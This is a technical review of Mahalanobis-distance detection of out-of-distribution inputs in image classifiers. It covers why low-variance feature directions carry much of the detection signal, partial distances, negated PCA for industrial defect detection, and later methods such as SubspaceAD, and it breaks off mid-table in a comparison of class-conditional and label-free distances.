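# Low-variance feature directions and Mahalanobis detection of out-of-distribution inputs

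## What does the Mahalanobis detector measure?

The Mahalanobis detector is a method for recognising inputs that differ from a neural network's training data. It compares the numbers the network computes for a new input with those it computed for the training inputs, and flags the new input if the distance between them is too large. This distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, measures an offset in any direction relative to how much the training data vary in that direction, so the same offset can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. The method is a standard baseline in computer vision, and recent detectors such as the one in *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) still build on it.

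An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will assign one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. If a detector flags the photograph as OOD, the system can decline to answer, call in a person or switch to a safe state, as Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++*.

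### Features, logits and the measures of success

Most layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of numbers called the feature vector. In the ResNet (a common type of image network) used throughout the early experiments, this list has 512 entries. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

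The simplest OOD detector, proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), uses the largest softmax probability as the measure of familiarity. But softmax probabilities only compare the classes with one another. They sum to one even when the input resembles none of the classes, so a class can get a high probability just because the others fit even worse.

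The detector gives each input a score and flags inputs by comparing the score with a threshold. Researchers usually report two measures. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the estimate is the fraction of pairs of OOD and ID test inputs that the score puts in the right order. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define it as the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector, as the results below show.

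### The score

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the usual form of the Mahalanobis detector. The detector uses a trained classifier and its labelled training data, and the classifier doesn't need retraining.

The first step is to average the feature vectors of each class, which gives a mean $\mu_c$ for every class $c$. The next is to subtract from each training feature vector the mean of its own class and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of what remains. A covariance matrix is a table with the variance of each feature on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a number for each pair of features that expresses how they vary together. Lee and colleagues pool the leftovers of all classes into a single matrix, the tied covariance. For a new input with feature vector $x$, the squared distance to class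 $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = (x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c),$$

and the score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. This is the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. (A variant without class labels, the marginal distance, measures from the overall mean instead.) Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front and call the result a confidence score, which changes nothing in the ranking.

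The paper's best-documented test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The OOD images came from SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. The FPR95 column below is 100 minus the detection rate the paper reports at the same threshold.

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| Mahalanobis score alone | 93.92 | 45.49 |
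| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |
| Mahalanobis score with input adjustment | 98.30 | 7.74 |
| Mahalanobis scores from several layers | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| Mahalanobis score with both additions | 99.14 | 3.58 |

ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant, flattens the softmax probabilities and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the highest one. The "input adjustment" in the table is a similar shift that lowers the Mahalanobis distance. The multi-layer version uses learned weights to sum the distances from several layers of the network.

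On its own, the score clearly beat softmax confidence but lost to ODIN. At the usual threshold, it still accepted almost half of the house numbers as ID, despite an AUROC near 94%. The results that made the method famous required the additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 images each from the ID and the OOD set. A referee for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, objected that detection is an ordinary two-class problem if one knows what the OOD data look like. Lee and colleagues had also tuned without OOD data, using adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier err. With this tuning, the full method reached an AUROC of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 24.2% on the same pair of datasets, while ODIN's AUROC fell to 86.5%, below that of softmax confidence. A good part of the method's advantage therefore remained without OOD data, though some of it depended on seeing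 the test distribution in advance.

### Why Lee and colleagues expected Gaussian classes

The case for the score rests on an equivalence from classical statistics. Suppose that the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes have the same covariance $\Sigma$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the density of class $c$ at $x$ is $-\tfrac12 d_c(x)$, which multiplies out to

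$$-\tfrac12\, x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} x \;-\; \tfrac12\, \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c .$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ as its density times its prior frequency, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. Because the classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, the term $-\tfrac12 x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ is the same for every class and cancels. Each class then has a score that is linear in $x$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and a constant term, so the probabilities have the form of a softmax classifier. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would not cancel, and the boundaries between classes would generally be curved.

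Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might" follow Gaussians of this kind. To support this, they replaced the softmax layer with a rule that picks the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN stayed about the same. On this view, the distance looks like a better-behaved measure of classification confidence, because it comes from the same model of the classes as the softmax output but is also large when an input is far from all of them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took this to be the intended explanation but rejected it.

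A softmax classifier does not require Gaussian classes, even though Gaussian classes with equal covariance produce one. Class probabilities depend only on the ratios between class densities, so any factor common to all the densities cancels. The quadratic term above is such a factor, so even if every assumption held, the Mahalanobis score would include a term that does not affect the classifier's probabilities. The accuracy result is also weak evidence for Gaussian classes, because a nearest-mean rule will classify well whenever the classes form tight, well-separated clusters, whatever their shape.

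*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) also gives a more practical reason to pool the covariance. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer samples than there are features has no inverse. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the ResNet has 512 features, so a separate matrix for each class would be unusable without further measures. Pooling uses all 50,000 training images to estimate one matrix.

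### The distance, one direction at a time

A change of axes makes it easier to see which offsets matter in the formula for $d_c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$, called the principal directions, along which the training features are uncorrelated. Each satisfies $\Sigma u_i = \lambda_i u_i$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along $u_i$. Therefore $\Sigma^{-1} u_i = u_i/\lambda_i$.

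Now write the offset from a class mean as a sum of steps along these directions, $x-\mu_c = \sum_i y_i u_i$, where $y_i = u_i^\top (x-\mu_c)$ is the length of the step along direction $i$. The inverse covariance divides each step by its own $\lambda_i$, and the cross terms vanish because the directions are perpendicular. What remains is

$$d_c(x) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Each term is the offset along that direction, measured in training standard deviations and then squared. Euclidean distance adds up the $y_i^2$ without dividing by the variance. Dividing gives low-variance directions their large weights, as Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*.

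Suppose a feature space has only two principal directions, a wide one with variance 9 (standard deviation 3) and a narrow one with variance 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1). An input 3 units from the class mean along the wide direction scores $3^2/9 = 1$, which is ordinary. An input 0.5 units from the mean along the narrow direction scores $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$. Its Euclidean distance from the mean is six times smaller, but it is five standard deviations away. An input would have to be 15 units from the mean along the wide direction to score 25.

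Since $\lambda_i$ is the average of $y_i^2$ over the training data (measured from each input's class mean), the average of $y_i^2/\lambda_i$ is 1 in every direction. A direction with half of the total variance therefore contributes no more to a training input's distance, on average, than a direction with a millionth of it. In a 512-dimensional space these contributions add up to 512 on average, and if most directions have little variance, most of that total comes from low-variance directions.

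*AP-OOD* (2026) shows that many other sets of vectors, not necessarily perpendicular, split the same squared distance into a sum of squares. The size of each term therefore depends on which set is used. Principal directions are the natural choice for studying variance, because each term then corresponds to one direction and its variance.

### Real features do not share a covariance

The same NIPS referee asked why the covariance should be the same for every class and whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable at all. After the rebuttal, the referee still wanted better justification.

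The problem comes from how a softmax classifier separates its classes. Apart from a constant, the logit for a class is the inner product of the feature vector and the class's weight vector, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *SphereFace* (2017), a paper on face recognition, explains that if all weight vectors have length one and the constants are zero, the predicted class depends only on the angles. The length of the feature vector still affects confidence. Lengthening a correctly classified feature vector widens the gaps between the logits, which raises the probability of the right class and lowers the training loss. *Learning Inward Scaled Hypersphere Embedding* (2018) shows the result in a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a two-dimensional feature space. The features spread out radially, with each class stretched along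 its own direction from the origin.

Classes whose clouds are long in different directions cannot have the same covariance. For example, two equally large classes might lie at right angles, one with variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other with the reverse. The tied covariance is the average of the two class covariances, with variance 5 in both directions. It describes neither class, and the Mahalanobis distance then ranks inputs exactly as Euclidean distance would.

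Ahuja and colleagues checked a case of this kind by training a small network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart. They plotted its two outputs and found two clusters with plainly different covariances. Giving each class its own covariance often improved detection, especially in the inner layers. With pictures of clothing as the OOD set for a digit classifier, AUROC rose from 75.3% to 93.5% at one inner layer but fell from 92.1% to 91.8% at the output layer. However, before fitting anything, they projected the features onto the directions that hold 99.5% of the variance, which at times removed up to 90% of the dimensions. We can therefore learn little from their comparison about the low-variance directions, most of which had been removed.

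Müller and Hein later measured the mismatch in large pretrained networks and found that it varied greatly between them. They rescaled the features so that the pooled variance was 1 in every direction, measured the variance of each class along random directions, and averaged the squared deviation from 1. This average was 0.26 for a SwinV2 network and 0.24 for a DeiT3, so a class variance typically differed from the pooled value by about half. For a vision transformer trained differently, it was only 0.05. The lengths of the SwinV2 feature vectors also had much heavier tails than Gaussian classes would produce.

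Long training does not by itself make the class clouds alike, even if it contracts them. Kim and Yoon base their analysis on neural collapse, a tendency late in training for the features of each class to contract towards the class mean while the means move into a symmetrical arrangement. If all the clouds shrink by the same factor, their shapes differ as much as before, and dividing by the pooled variance cancels the shrinkage. Complete collapse is also rare in practice.

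Kamoi and Kobayashi plotted the contours of the tied-covariance distance over the two-dimensional features of an MNIST classifier, and the ellipses did not follow the classes. The same distance still beat softmax confidence without tuning on the 512-dimensional features of the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and with its additions it was among the best detectors of its time. If the model of the classes was wrong, something else in those features must have distinguished the unfamiliar images.

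## Which feature directions carry the detection signal?

Kamoi and Kobayashi looked for the detection signal in the directions along which the training features barely vary. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, they expected a few principal directions to contain almost all of the variance and almost all of the information that separates the classes. The shared covariance would misdescribe the classes mainly along those directions. The other directions would matter little to the classifier, so a wrong model of the classes would do little harm there, and an unfamiliar input might still differ from the training inputs along them.

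### A clue from adversarial images

Li and Li (2016) had explored a similar idea in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*. They studied a VGG network (an older type of image classifier) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took features from its first fully connected layer for 50,000 ordinary photographs and 4,000 adversarial images, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the principal directions and rank them by variance.

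The adversarial images lay among the ordinary ones, mostly near the centre, along the two directions of greatest variance. Along directions far down the variance ranking, such as 3,547 and 3,844, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the centre. In general, the adversarial images spread less than ordinary photographs along the first 500 to 700 directions and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500.

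Using these last directions, Li and Li easily built a classifier that told adversarial images from ordinary ones with more than 99% accuracy. They then abandoned it because the low-variance directions contribute almost nothing to the network's own classification, so an attacker who knows about the detector can erase the attack's traces there and still fool the network. This is a serious weakness in a defence against attacks, but it matters less for out-of-distribution inputs such as photographs of house numbers, which nobody has altered to evade a detector.

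### The partial Mahalanobis distance

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked whether natural OOD images show a similar pattern, using the same CIFAR-10 ResNet and SVHN house numbers as Lee and colleagues. They subtracted the nearest class mean from each feature vector and ran PCA on the residuals. The first several directions explained almost all of the variance in the training data. But the house numbers and adversarial images both varied more than the CIFAR-10 images even along directions where the training data had little variance.

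To find out how much this helps detection, they restricted the Mahalanobis sum to a chosen set $S$ of principal directions:

$$\Delta_S^2(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

This is the partial Mahalanobis distance, where $y_i$ is the offset from the class mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the training variance along that direction. The directions are ranked from largest variance to smallest. If $S$ contains all 512 directions, the formula gives the full squared distance. For any one class mean, the full squared distance is the sum of a high-variance part, with $S = \{1, \dots, n\}$, and a low-variance part, with $S = \{n+1, \dots, 512\}$.

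Kamoi and Kobayashi cut after the ninth direction. The first nine explain about 70% of the variance.

| Directions in the sum | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Euclidean distance, for comparison | 89.33 |

Leaving out the nine directions with most of the variance did not make detection worse. Using only those nine, the score put about 12 of every 100 pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 image in the wrong order, compared with 6 using only the other 503. Euclidean distance did about as badly as the nine alone, which is consistent with its depending mostly on the directions with large offsets.

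The first of these findings is weaker than it looks. Each direction adds 1, on average, to the squared distance of a training input, so the first nine contribute about 9 of 512, or less than 2%. Removing them could hardly change the ranking unless the OOD images lay very far out along them. Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, state a related result as a theorem: as the share of variance explained by the leading directions approaches 100%, the Mahalanobis distance approaches the distance computed from the remaining directions alone. This happens because the distance divides by the variances of the remaining directions, which shrink toward zero. The theorem does not establish whether real OOD inputs lie further out along those directions than ID inputs do.

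The comparison between 94.05% and 88.09% is more informative, but it is between 503 directions and nine, and a sum over more directions can detect better merely because it combines more evidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not score the last nine directions alone, or nine from the middle, which would have separated the effect of low variance from the effect of the number of directions. They also call their choice of the first nine arbitrary and give no results for any other cutoff.

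The nine high-variance directions score 88.09%, nearly matching the 89.88% that Lee and colleagues reported for the standard baseline, softmax confidence, on the same pair of datasets. The experiment supports the view that the low-variance directions hold enough information to reproduce the full detector's performance, but it doesn't show that the high-variance directions hold none.

### Are these directions useful for classification?

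The other half of the hypothesis was that the low-variance directions matter little for telling the classes apart. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by training logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the CIFAR-10 class from different subsets of the principal directions. Its accuracy was 94.1% both with all 512 directions and with only the first nine, but 20.5% with directions 10 to 512. Guessing would give 10%.

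The nine directions here differ from the nine in the detection result, so the two results are not the exact opposites they appear to be. Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the class means before ranking the directions for the detection test, which removes the differences between classes from the variance, but they left the means in for the classification test. Ten class means, measured from their common centre, span at most nine dimensions. If the classes are well separated, nine directions can therefore hold nearly all of the differences between them, which would explain why nine were enough for classification.

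The proper counterpart to the classification test is therefore the marginal distance, which ignores labels and so does not remove the class means. With this distance too, removing the first nine directions barely changed AUROC, from 93.92% to 93.94%. The remaining directions, though nearly useless to a linear classifier, detect house numbers about as well as the full set does with this distance.

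The test shows that the classifier can do without these directions, but the evidence supports calling them only "nearly useless." An accuracy of 20.5% is twice the chance level, and logistic regression finds only linear boundaries, so a nonlinear classifier might extract more.

If the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence draw on different information, a detector that uses both should beat either alone. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding the softmax-based ODIN score to the Mahalanobis scores from several layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They tuned the combination on images of house numbers and tested it on OOD images from TinyImageNet and LSUN. ODIN reached AUROCs of 82.9% and 81.1% respectively, the Mahalanobis score 87.8% and 86.1%, and the combination 98.3% and 98.4%. Gains of that size are hard to explain if the two scores measure the same thing, but they depended on suitable tuning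 data. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the combination on adversarial images instead, its AUROC on house numbers fell to 38.2%, compared with 67.5% for the Mahalanobis score without ODIN. Adversarial images attack the softmax output directly, so they are a poor guide to how much weight a detector should give it.

### Does the result carry over to other tests?

The main partial-distance experiment covers one network and one pair of datasets. Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests on adversarial images covered two types of network, three training sets and four kinds of attack. Across these 24 combinations, dropping the first nine directions from the label-free distance changed AUROC by between −0.5 and +1.6 points. They also tuned detectors on one kind of attack and tested them on the three others. Without the first nine directions, 15 of the 18 results improved, by up to 5.4 points, and the other three,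 all for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, got worse, by up to 4.2 points. But we would expect small changes anyway, given the arithmetic above, and Kamoi and Kobayashi did not run a matching test of the first nine directions by themselves.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also found networks for which the pattern did not seem to hold. These networks were trained by metric learning, in which a network learns to place images of the same class close together and classifies a new image by its distance to known examples. With handwritten characters from Omniglot as the ID data and from EMNIST as the OOD data, the label-free Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 80.65% on an ordinary classifier, compared with 47.48% for Euclidean distance. On two metric-learning networks, Euclidean distance did better, by 84.71% to 80.34% on one and by 72.43% to 57.47% on the other. With photographs of birds as the ID data,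 the Mahalanobis distance did better on the metric-learning networks too.

Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that low-variance directions do not always help detection in networks trained to make Euclidean distances meaningful. Their evidence is indirect, since they compared complete distances and did not split them by direction. Still, it is plausible that networks trained this way are an exception to the usual benefit of low-variance directions.

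A direct test on another pair of datasets gave the opposite result. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The two datasets contain similar photographs but have different classes, so this is near-OOD detection, in which the OOD inputs closely resemble the ID classes. House numbers are far-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR images because they clearly differ from anything in its training set.

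Ren and colleagues tried every possible cutoff, starting with the direction of greatest variance and adding the others in order of decreasing variance. AUROC rose to a peak of 79.72% at 76 directions, then declined to about 75% with all of them. When they started from the full set and removed the high-variance directions first, AUROC fell. Along roughly the first 120 directions, the CIFAR-10 images were further from the class means on average than the CIFAR-100 images. Along the rest, the two sets were about equally far from the class means, so those directions added a large amount to every score without helping to separate the sets.

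Ren and colleagues conjectured that the high-variance directions describe what distinguishes kinds of objects, and the low-variance directions what such photographs have in common. To see whether this could produce the failure, they simulated data with 1,024 dimensions in which only the first separated ID from OOD inputs. The sum over the other 1,023 obscured most of the difference, and the full distance reached an AUROC of only 83.13%. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that real features work this way, because Ren and colleagues chose where to put the signal.

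*SSD* (2021) used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the same two datasets in reversed roles, with features from a network trained without class labels. It computed a separate AUROC for each principal direction, which avoids comparing a long sum with a short one. The directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets least. This is evidence against a general rule that far-OOD inputs stand out in low-variance directions and near-OOD inputs in high-variance ones.

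The two experiments differ in both training method and ID set, so we can't tell which of these changed the directions that carry the signal. But the resemblance between ID and OOD images alone doesn't determine which directions carry it. Janiak and colleagues also found varying results on newer pretrained models when they added and removed directions in order of variance.

### Defects in manufactured products

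Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) reached much the same conclusion as Kamoi and Kobayashi in a different setting. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, they wanted to detect faulty products from photographs when only photographs of good ones are available for fitting. They used MVTec AD, a public dataset of 15 kinds of objects and materials, such as screws and carpet. Its 3,629 training images show no defects, and its 1,725 test images include scratched, dented, contaminated and broken items.

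They used an EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, without training it further. For each kind of product, they computed the features of the good items, fitted a single Gaussian to them, and scored a test image by its Mahalanobis distance to the mean. One mean is enough because there are no classes to distinguish within a product. They repeated this at nine successive depths of the network, which they call levels, and also added up the nine distances.

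With 272 features at level 7 and about 240 training images per product, the ordinary covariance matrix has no inverse. Rippel and colleagues therefore blended it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which raises the smallest variances and makes the matrix invertible.

The Mahalanobis distance performed best at level 7, with an average AUROC of 96.7% over the 15 products. Euclidean distance to the mean reached 82.9% at the same level. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation, which ignores how the features vary together, raised this only to 85.1%. Most of the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance therefore came from accounting for correlations between features.

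A small example shows how correlations can matter this much. Take two features, each with variance 1, that have a correlation of 0.98. The direction in which both rise has variance 1.98, and the direction in which one rises while the other falls has variance 0.02. Suppose that in an image the first feature is one standard deviation above its mean and the second is one below. Each value is ordinary by itself, and if we scale the features separately, the squared distance is $1 + 1 = 2$. But the whole offset lies along the low-variance direction, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is $2/0.02 = 100$. A direction can therefore have low variance even when the features it combines each vary a lot, because normal images rarely break the relationship between them.

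### Negated PCA

Rippel and colleagues tested which directions carry the detection signal by removing some of them before fitting the Gaussian. Ordinary PCA compresses data by keeping the directions of greatest variance until they account for, say, 99% of the total. Negated PCA keeps only the directions of least variance, so "Negated PCA 1%" keeps the directions that ordinary PCA at 99% discards.

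| Directions kept | Level 7, AUROC (%) | All levels summed, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| PCA 99% | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| PCA 95% | 87.1 | 82.2 |
| Negated PCA 1% | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Negated PCA 0.1% | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Negated PCA 0.01% | 89.6 | 94.0 |

At level 7, the directions that hold the last 1% of the variance did almost as well as the full set, and better than all the other directions together. In the last row, negated PCA at 0.01% kept about 16 of the 272 directions on average. These directions account for one ten-thousandth of the variance in the images of good products, yet they gave an AUROC of 89.6%.

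This partly answers the objection about the number of directions, because the low-variance group here had only 16, so its performance can't come from summing many terms. The table doesn't include a score for the 16 directions of greatest variance, which would complete the comparison.

With the levels summed, negated PCA at 1% scored higher than the full set, 95.6% to 94.8%, but the difference is smaller than either standard error (1.3 and 1.6 points). In a second run, which added altered copies of the training images, the average rose from 95.2% to 95.8%. About four fifths of that gain came from one product category, a metal grid, which rose from 81.7% to 89.7%. The other 14 categories changed by 1.3 points or less in either direction. Removing the high-variance directions did not lower the average score on this benchmark, but there is no sign of a general benefit. It also raised the number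 of false alarms at a threshold derived from the Gaussian model.

Rippel and colleagues wrote that the low-variance components are "crucial" for telling good items from defective ones. But in their own results, the directions with 99% of the variance reached 93.4% at level 7 by themselves, so most of the detection ability remained without the low-variance components. The high- and low-variance directions appear to overlap a good deal in what they can detect.

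The effect of negated PCA also depended on depth within the network. At 0.01%, it raised AUROC from 60.3% to 69.9% at level 1 but lowered it from 82.1% to 72.3% at level 5. Ordinary PCA at 99% did worse than the full set at every level.

### Why features learned from good items alone may miss defects

Many defect detectors of the time learned their features from scratch, using only images of good products. A common design was the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An image that the network rebuilds badly counts as defective. These methods did much worse on MVTec AD than methods that used features from ImageNet, and Rippel and colleagues thought their PCA results could explain why.

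A network trained only on good items learns to represent how good items differ from one another. It has no examples from which to learn combinations of features that never occur in good items, but the PCA results suggest that these are the combinations that reveal defects. A network trained on the many kinds of object in ImageNet has already learned to represent them for reasons unrelated to defects, and they can still be used to detect defects in images of screws.

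The comparison in the paper fits this account. An autoencoder reached an AUROC of 78.8% or 81.8%, depending on how its errors were turned into a score, while the Mahalanobis distance with negated PCA reached 95.8%. But the autoencoder also had a different architecture, far less training data and a different kind of score, any of which could have lowered its results. Rippel and colleagues did not check whether the useful directions were missing from the features of a network trained only on good items.

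They gave a similar reason for the weak results of one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around the normal data. This method reached only 78.1% with the same EfficientNet features, so the weak result must come from how it used them. The version they tested measures similarity by Euclidean distance, to which low-variance directions contribute very little.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet had been trained on the ID data, and the low-variance directions were hardly needed to tell its ten classes apart. The EfficientNet had never been trained on screws, so a direction along which good screws barely vary may be one along which ImageNet photographs vary a great deal, and it may be very useful for classifying them. Both studies found the signal in directions with little ID variance, but only Kamoi and Kobayashi showed that those directions were hardly needed for classification.

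### Is low variance the right way to choose?

*Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière, 2023) found that the best number of low-variance directions to keep varied with the product and the level, and was often fewer than all of them. The paper computed the AUROC of negated PCA for every possible number of directions on the same EfficientNet-B4 and MVTec AD.

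They then looked for a rule that could find the best choice of directions without defective examples. One rule placed the cut at the largest jump between successive variances. Another looked for directions along which the data passed a test for a Gaussian shape. Neither matched the best choice reliably. A third, which used artificially damaged pictures of good items, came closer on the product they showed. This suggests that some idea of what a defect looks like helps more than the variances alone.

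In *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, Gula and Bertoldo (2023) chose directions by their effect on AUROC instead of by their variance. Using the smaller EfficientNet-B0, they started with no directions and repeatedly added whichever raised the AUROC most. This beat both ordinary and negated PCA, usually with only 30 to 40 directions. For seven of the 15 products, including bottles, hazelnuts and leather, fewer than ten directions separated good items from defective ones almost perfectly.

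These figures are upper bounds, because Gula and Bertoldo deliberately chose the directions on the same test images they used for scoring. MVTec AD has only 115 test images per product on average, and with so few images, a search through hundreds of directions will find some that separate normal from defective images by chance. When Gula and Bertoldo chose directions using some defective images and tested them on others, the advantage did not generalize well.

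Even allowing for luck, the free search could not have improved on negated PCA so much if variance were a precise guide to the useful directions. Many low-variance directions probably contribute nothing to detecting a given defect. But nobody knows in advance which ones, and without examples of defects, variance is one of the few guides available.

### A descendant from 2026

Recent defect detectors still rely on the same idea. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) can work from a single photograph of a defect-free item. It adds 30 rotated copies to get more data, then divides each image into small square patches. DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabeled images, computes a 1,536-dimensional feature vector for each patch. PCA then finds the principal subspace, which is spanned by the directions that hold 99% of the variance among these vectors.

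A patch from a new photograph gets a score equal to the squared length of its residual, the part of its feature vector that lies outside this subspace:

$$s(x) = \lVert (x-\mu) - CC^\top (x-\mu) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the patch features and the columns of $C$ are the directions that PCA kept. The product $CC^\top(x-\mu)$ is the part of the offset that lies inside the subspace, so subtracting it leaves the rest. The score for the whole photograph is the average over the worst 1% of patches.

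Like negated PCA at 1%, this method uses only the lowest-variance directions that together account for 1% of the variance. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't divide by each direction's variance. The table gives the AUROC for deciding whether a photograph shows a defect, on MVTec AD and on VisA, a newer and more varied dataset. AnomalyDINO, the best earlier method in the comparison, stores the features of normal patches and finds the nearest one to each test patch.

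| Photographs of good items | SubspaceAD, MVTec AD | AnomalyDINO, MVTec AD | SubspaceAD, VisA | AnomalyDINO, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 92.6 |
| All available | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.2 | 97.6 |

With a single reference photograph, SubspaceAD slightly exceeds the 96.7% that Rippel and colleagues got from all the training images. Much of this result must be due to the features, since DINOv2 is far larger and newer than EfficientNet-B4, and smaller versions of DINOv2 did worse. But SubspaceAD discards 99% of the normal variance, so the remaining 1% must contain information useful for detection.

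Lendering and colleagues also offer less convincing evidence for their claim that defects show up mainly in the residual. When they raised the share of variance inside the subspace from 99% to 100%, AUROC on MVTec AD with one photograph fell from 98.1% to 45.6%. But a subspace that holds all the variance leaves no residual beyond rounding errors, so a score based on the residual would have failed wherever the defects showed up. Scoring patches by their position inside the subspace would have tested the claim. Their more useful finding is that any share between 95% and 99% gave nearly the same results.

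*MaRS* (2026) argues for dividing by the variance even within the residual. For each direction in the residuals of a medical-imaging dataset, it divided the average squared deviation of OOD inputs by that of ID inputs. This ratio was 1.64 times larger along the low-variance directions than along those that held the first 90% of the residual variance. Because these are averages per direction, the difference cannot come from the number of directions in each group. The result covers only one dataset, but it provides a kind of measurement missing from the 2020 partial-distance test.

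The choice of reference images can affect which defects SubspaceAD misses. Lendering and colleagues left out rotated copies of the reference images for the transistors in MVTec AD, because good transistors always appear the same way up and a rotated one counts as a defect. When they put the rotated copies back in, AUROC with one reference photograph dropped from 96.6% to 89.1%, even though the network and the defects were the same. The rotated copies made orientation vary among the good transistors, so the directions that encode it moved into the subspace that the detector ignores.

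## Does the detector need class labels?

If detection depends so little on what separates the classes, the detector may not need to know the classes at all. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which describes all the training features with a single Gaussian. Fitting it takes only the overall mean $\mu_0$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$ of the features around that mean. An input with feature vector $x$ then scores

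$$d_0(x) = (x-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (x-\mu_0).$$

The class-conditional distance is measured from the nearest class mean, and its tied covariance $\Sigma$ contains only the spread within classes. The single Gaussian's covariance $\Sigma_0$ also contains the spread of the class means around the overall mean. The single Gaussian looks like a worse model of the features, because a network that separates ten classes well produces ten clusters, and the overall mean may lie in a gap between them with no training inputs.

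Ignoring the class labels made no difference on the final-layer features of the CIFAR-10 ResNet. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, the class-conditional and marginal distances both reached an AUROC of 93.92%. The results were still close when Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the distances from several layers (98.37% class-conditional, 98.33% marginal) and when they also added the input adjustment (99.14% and 99.10%).

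They then ran the full method, with both additions, on 18 combinations of network, ID set and OOD set. The networks were a ResNet and a DenseNet (another common image classifier), each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers. The OOD sets included TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and LSUN, which contains photographs of rooms and other scenes. The marginal distance did better in eight combinations, worse in four and equally well in six, and the gap was never more than 0.8 points.

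These 18 results are weaker evidence than they look. The class-conditional distance scored at least 97.1% in all of them, which left little room for a difference. Even so, at the largest gap, 98.4% against 97.6%, the marginal distance put about 50% more pairs of images in the wrong order than the class-conditional distance did. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tuned each detector on 1,000 images from the OOD set they tested it on, which can hide a weakness in the underlying distance. Their comparison on final-layer features alone avoids this tuning but covers only one pair of datasets.

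### Where the two versions disagree

The gaps were much larger when Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned a detector on one kind of anomaly and tested it on another. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the most revealing cases.

| Network and ID set | Tuned on | Tested on | Class-conditional | Marginal |
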